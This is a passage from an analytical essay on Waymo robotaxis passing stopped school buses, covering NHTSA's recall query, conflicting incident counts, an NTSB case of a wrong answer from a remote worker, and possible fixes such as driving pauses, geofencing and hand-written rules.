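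NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026 to assess whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said it had updated all the cars. The query is also meant to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to the filing quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding that the fix failed.

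The official documents give three different numbers of vehicles. NHTSA's figure of 2,000 in October 2025 was an estimate. The 3,067 in the recall was Waymo's own count of cars that had run the faulty software. The query covers 2,895, or 172 fewer, perhaps because Waymo had retired some cars by then. The incident counts differ more, because they cover different things:

| Date | Count | What it covers |
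|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 19 | Illegal passes documented by the Austin district |
| 1 December 2025 | 20 | Citations in Austin since the school year began |
| December 2025 | 6 | Illegal passes in Atlanta since May |
| December 2025 | 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the August fault |
| January 2026 | 23 or 24 | Illegal passes in Austin |
| November 2026 | 8 | Austin citations listed in NHTSA's query |

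The Atlanta figure comes from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and the lower January figure from Education Week (2026). The eight citations are only part of NHTSA's count. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency treats the total as confidential.

When Waymo filed its recall, its cars had received 20 citations in Austin alone, but the company linked only 12 citations to the August fault. At least eight therefore had a different cause, or one that Waymo had not yet established. The Atlanta count begins in May, so any passes there before the release that Waymo blames also need another explanation. A perfect fix for the August fault would have left these other failures in place.

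The local counts can't account for NHTSA's majority either. Austin and Atlanta had together documented 25 passes by 20 November, and Austin added about five more by mid-January. If NHTSA counted all 25, it must have found at least 26 later passes, most of which are missing from the local counts.

The update may have helped even if most incidents happened after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose 20 incidents happened in the eight weeks before the update was complete and 30 in the next 30 school weeks. The weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 1. If all 30 had happened by the end of February, within about 13 school weeks, the rate would have fallen only to 2.3. Without NHTSA's dates and totals, outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

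Waymo told Reuters that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, luck is unlikely to be the reason. March to early November included about 24 school weeks, and even at a rate of one citation a month, the chance of receiving none in that time is about 0.2%. Waymo may have corrected the remaining faults, or its cars may have met fewer school buses. Some illegal passes may also have gone unrecorded, since a citation requires a witness or video. Koopman suspects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that there were many more incidents where school buses have no enforcement cameras.

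### A wrong answer from a remote worker

In one incident after the update, the car stopped correctly but drove on after a person gave it wrong information. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was travelling east on a five-lane, undivided road in Austin. A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The weather was clear. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three cars then passed the bus on the westbound side.

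The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane beside it. A worker in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

This was a correction in context, and it worked immediately. But the car had been right to stop, so the "correction" introduced the mistake.

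The software could have treated the answer as evidence instead of as permission to go. Suppose the sensors indicated a 90% chance that the signals were active, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active are

$$\frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} = \frac{9}{19},$$

which is a probability of 32%. That is far too high to justify passing a bus that children may be boarding. Even if the sensors had indicated only a 50% chance, a 5% risk would remain after the answer. If the car could go only when the risk was below 1%, it would need three independent "No" answers in the first case and two in the second.

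These numbers are invented. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the worker may have had a poor view of the bus or misunderstood the question. But a car that gave little weight to advice might wait a long time behind a parked bus whose lights were off.

Such advice applies to one scene. If the worker had answered "Yes", the car would presumably have waited, but that answer alone would not have helped the next Waymo that met a school bus. A developer could save such exchanges and train on them, but the label saved from this one would be wrong.

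### What kind of failure it was

Waymo's filing contains the best available explanation for many of the passes before the update: a wrong prediction combined with two rules in the wrong order. Waymo has an interest in describing a single fault that it has already repaired, but it gave this account to a regulator that was investigating it and could ask for more information.

Waymo explained the Atlanta incident differently, saying that the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to a Reuters report quoted by The Autopian. That would make the incident a detection failure. The angle could explain why the car started around the front of the bus, but it is a weaker explanation for why the car then continued past the stop arm on the other side. By then, though, stopping beside the bus might not have been any safer.

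Hafezizadeh's description suggests a failure of learning. He told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. A stop arm carries a stop sign, and a network that had learned to stop and then go at ordinary signs could do the same at a bus, which would fit the claim about rare exceptions. But the fault described in Waymo's filing would also make a car stop and then go, so we can't tell from video of the incidents which explanation is right.

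The cars might also have learned from people who break the law. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) suggests that Waymo appears to be adopting dangerous human habits as it tries to make its cars drive more assertively. Austin's drivers illegally pass the district's buses a little over 7,000 times a year. Any such passes left in a developer's training recordings would be mislabelled examples. But in its filing, Waymo attributes the problem to a change in how the cars predicted other road users, and doesn't mention imitation.

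Human error only partly explains the last step of the January incident. Waymo's engineers had designed a system in which one wrong answer from a remote worker could send a car past a bus with its stop arms out. The company could train these workers better and still have the same weakness.

Stopped school buses may be too common to count as rare exceptions. Austin's school district has 519 buses. If each makes 20 stops a day with its lights flashing, 175 days a year, they make about 1.8 million such stops a year. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in 2025, so the company's engineers should have been able to collect plenty of examples. In that case, the failures are weak evidence about how systems handle rare exceptions. However, a bus on the far side of a five-lane road, or one approached from a side street, is much less common than a bus that stops directly ahead.

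The causes of most passes after the update are not public, so it is unclear whether a network failed to learn from its examples or whether retraining would have prevented those passes. But even a well-equipped developer, working on a well-known exception, needed more than one software update to correct it. That may simply be because several separate faults each made a car drive past a bus.

### Ticketed drivers and updated fleets

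The Austin district installed cameras on its buses in 2024, and drivers who passed them illegally began to receive tickets. School Transportation News reports that there had previously been 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year. The number fell to just over 7,000, which Hafezizadeh linked to a decrease in repeat offenders. This suggests that people learn from one ticket, while Waymo's cars went on making the same mistake.

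However, a low rate of repeat offences doesn't prove that tickets change how drivers behave. If 7,000 passes a year were spread at random over 700,000 drivers, each driver would have about a 1% chance of committing one in a given year. About 99% of ticketed drivers would then have no violation the following year, even if the ticket had no effect. The fall in the total is better evidence, but the earlier figures date from before the buses had these cameras, so they may not be comparable with the later ones.

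The comparison also depends on what counts as one driver. Waymo's cars run the same software, so Austin's 24 violations can be seen as repeat offenses by one driver. If each car counts as a driver instead, most of the 3,067 cars probably never passed a school bus illegally, and very few can have done it twice.

A better measure would be the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo told Fox Business, in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in this respect. Austin's figures are too crude to check this. In the first half of the school year, Waymo's cars committed 24 violations, about 0.7% of the roughly 3,500 the district could expect from all drivers. The cars did better than people only if they made up more than 0.7% of the traffic that met stopped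 buses. Most of the 24 violations also came before the update was complete.

A ticket corrects only the driver who gets it, but Waymo's update also corrected cars that had never made the mistake, and it reached the whole fleet in 12 days. However, the August release had been able to spread the fault because every car runs the same software. A city's human drivers are very unlikely to all pick up the same new bad habit in one month.

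When asked about school buses, Waymo has often pointed to its overall safety record. It says its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians. NPR notes that two independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

This record is important, but it is weak evidence of how the cars behave around school buses. According to Waymo, the August fault caused no collisions, so none of those passes affected the crash figures. The passes were also rare for the distance driven. Austin documented 19 in roughly 14 weeks, while the whole fleet drove about 28 million miles. A developer that judged its cars by crashes per mile would have seen almost no sign of the problem, which is the kind of neglect described in the second premise.

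### Fixes that bypass learning

As a remedy that required no learning, the Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent software fixes sufficient.

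From its first day, the pause would have prevented most of the passes, whatever their causes. Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours. If the company's crash figures are right, the pause might have led to more injuries, because some passengers would have travelled in cars with human drivers instead.

In 2026, after its cars had trouble around construction zones, Waymo limited their freeway driving until engineers could find and address the causes, according to a recall filing published by NHTSA (2026). It began updating the cars on 16 June and resuming freeway trips on 25 June. The restriction protected people while the fault was known but not yet fixed. In the school-bus case, cars continued to pass stopped buses during that period, which ran from October to 17 November.

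Restrictions like these suit exceptions that occur at known times or places. Nobody can say in advance where an ambulance will need to get through, or where a fire will close a street. At a scene such as a fire, officials can use emergency geofencing. They send the operators of driverless cars a boundary on a digital map, and the operators keep their cars out of that area, so the cars don't have to recognise flares, hoses or an officer's gestures. This could prevent many cars from driving into emergency scenes if the message arrives in time. It would help much less with an ambulance on its way to hospital, because the area the ambulance needs clear changes every few seconds.

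A bus or ambulance could also signal its presence. The Autopian suggests audio tones or a short-range radio signal to alert automated vehicles when children may be getting on or off. In Atlanta, such a signal could have reached the car even if the bus's lights were out of view. In January, the car could have used it to answer the question it sent to Michigan. But the signal would not have prevented the fault described in Waymo's filing, because those cars had already recognised the bus and begun to yield.

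A hand-written rule could address that fault directly by requiring a car that has stopped for a school bus to stay there until the lights are off and the stop arm is in. The rule could also require the car to wait if it can't tell whether the signals are active. This second requirement would have kept the Waymo in place on 12 January, unless the remote worker's answer could override the rule. Cars following the rule would sometimes wait unnecessarily behind parked buses.

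Even this rule has to be ranked against others. Suppose a car has stopped for a school bus, children are crossing in front of it, and an ambulance comes up behind with its siren on. Waymo's updated software, as the company describes it, does not rank making way for another vehicle above staying stopped for the bus, so the car would be expected to wait. This protects the children but may delay the ambulance.
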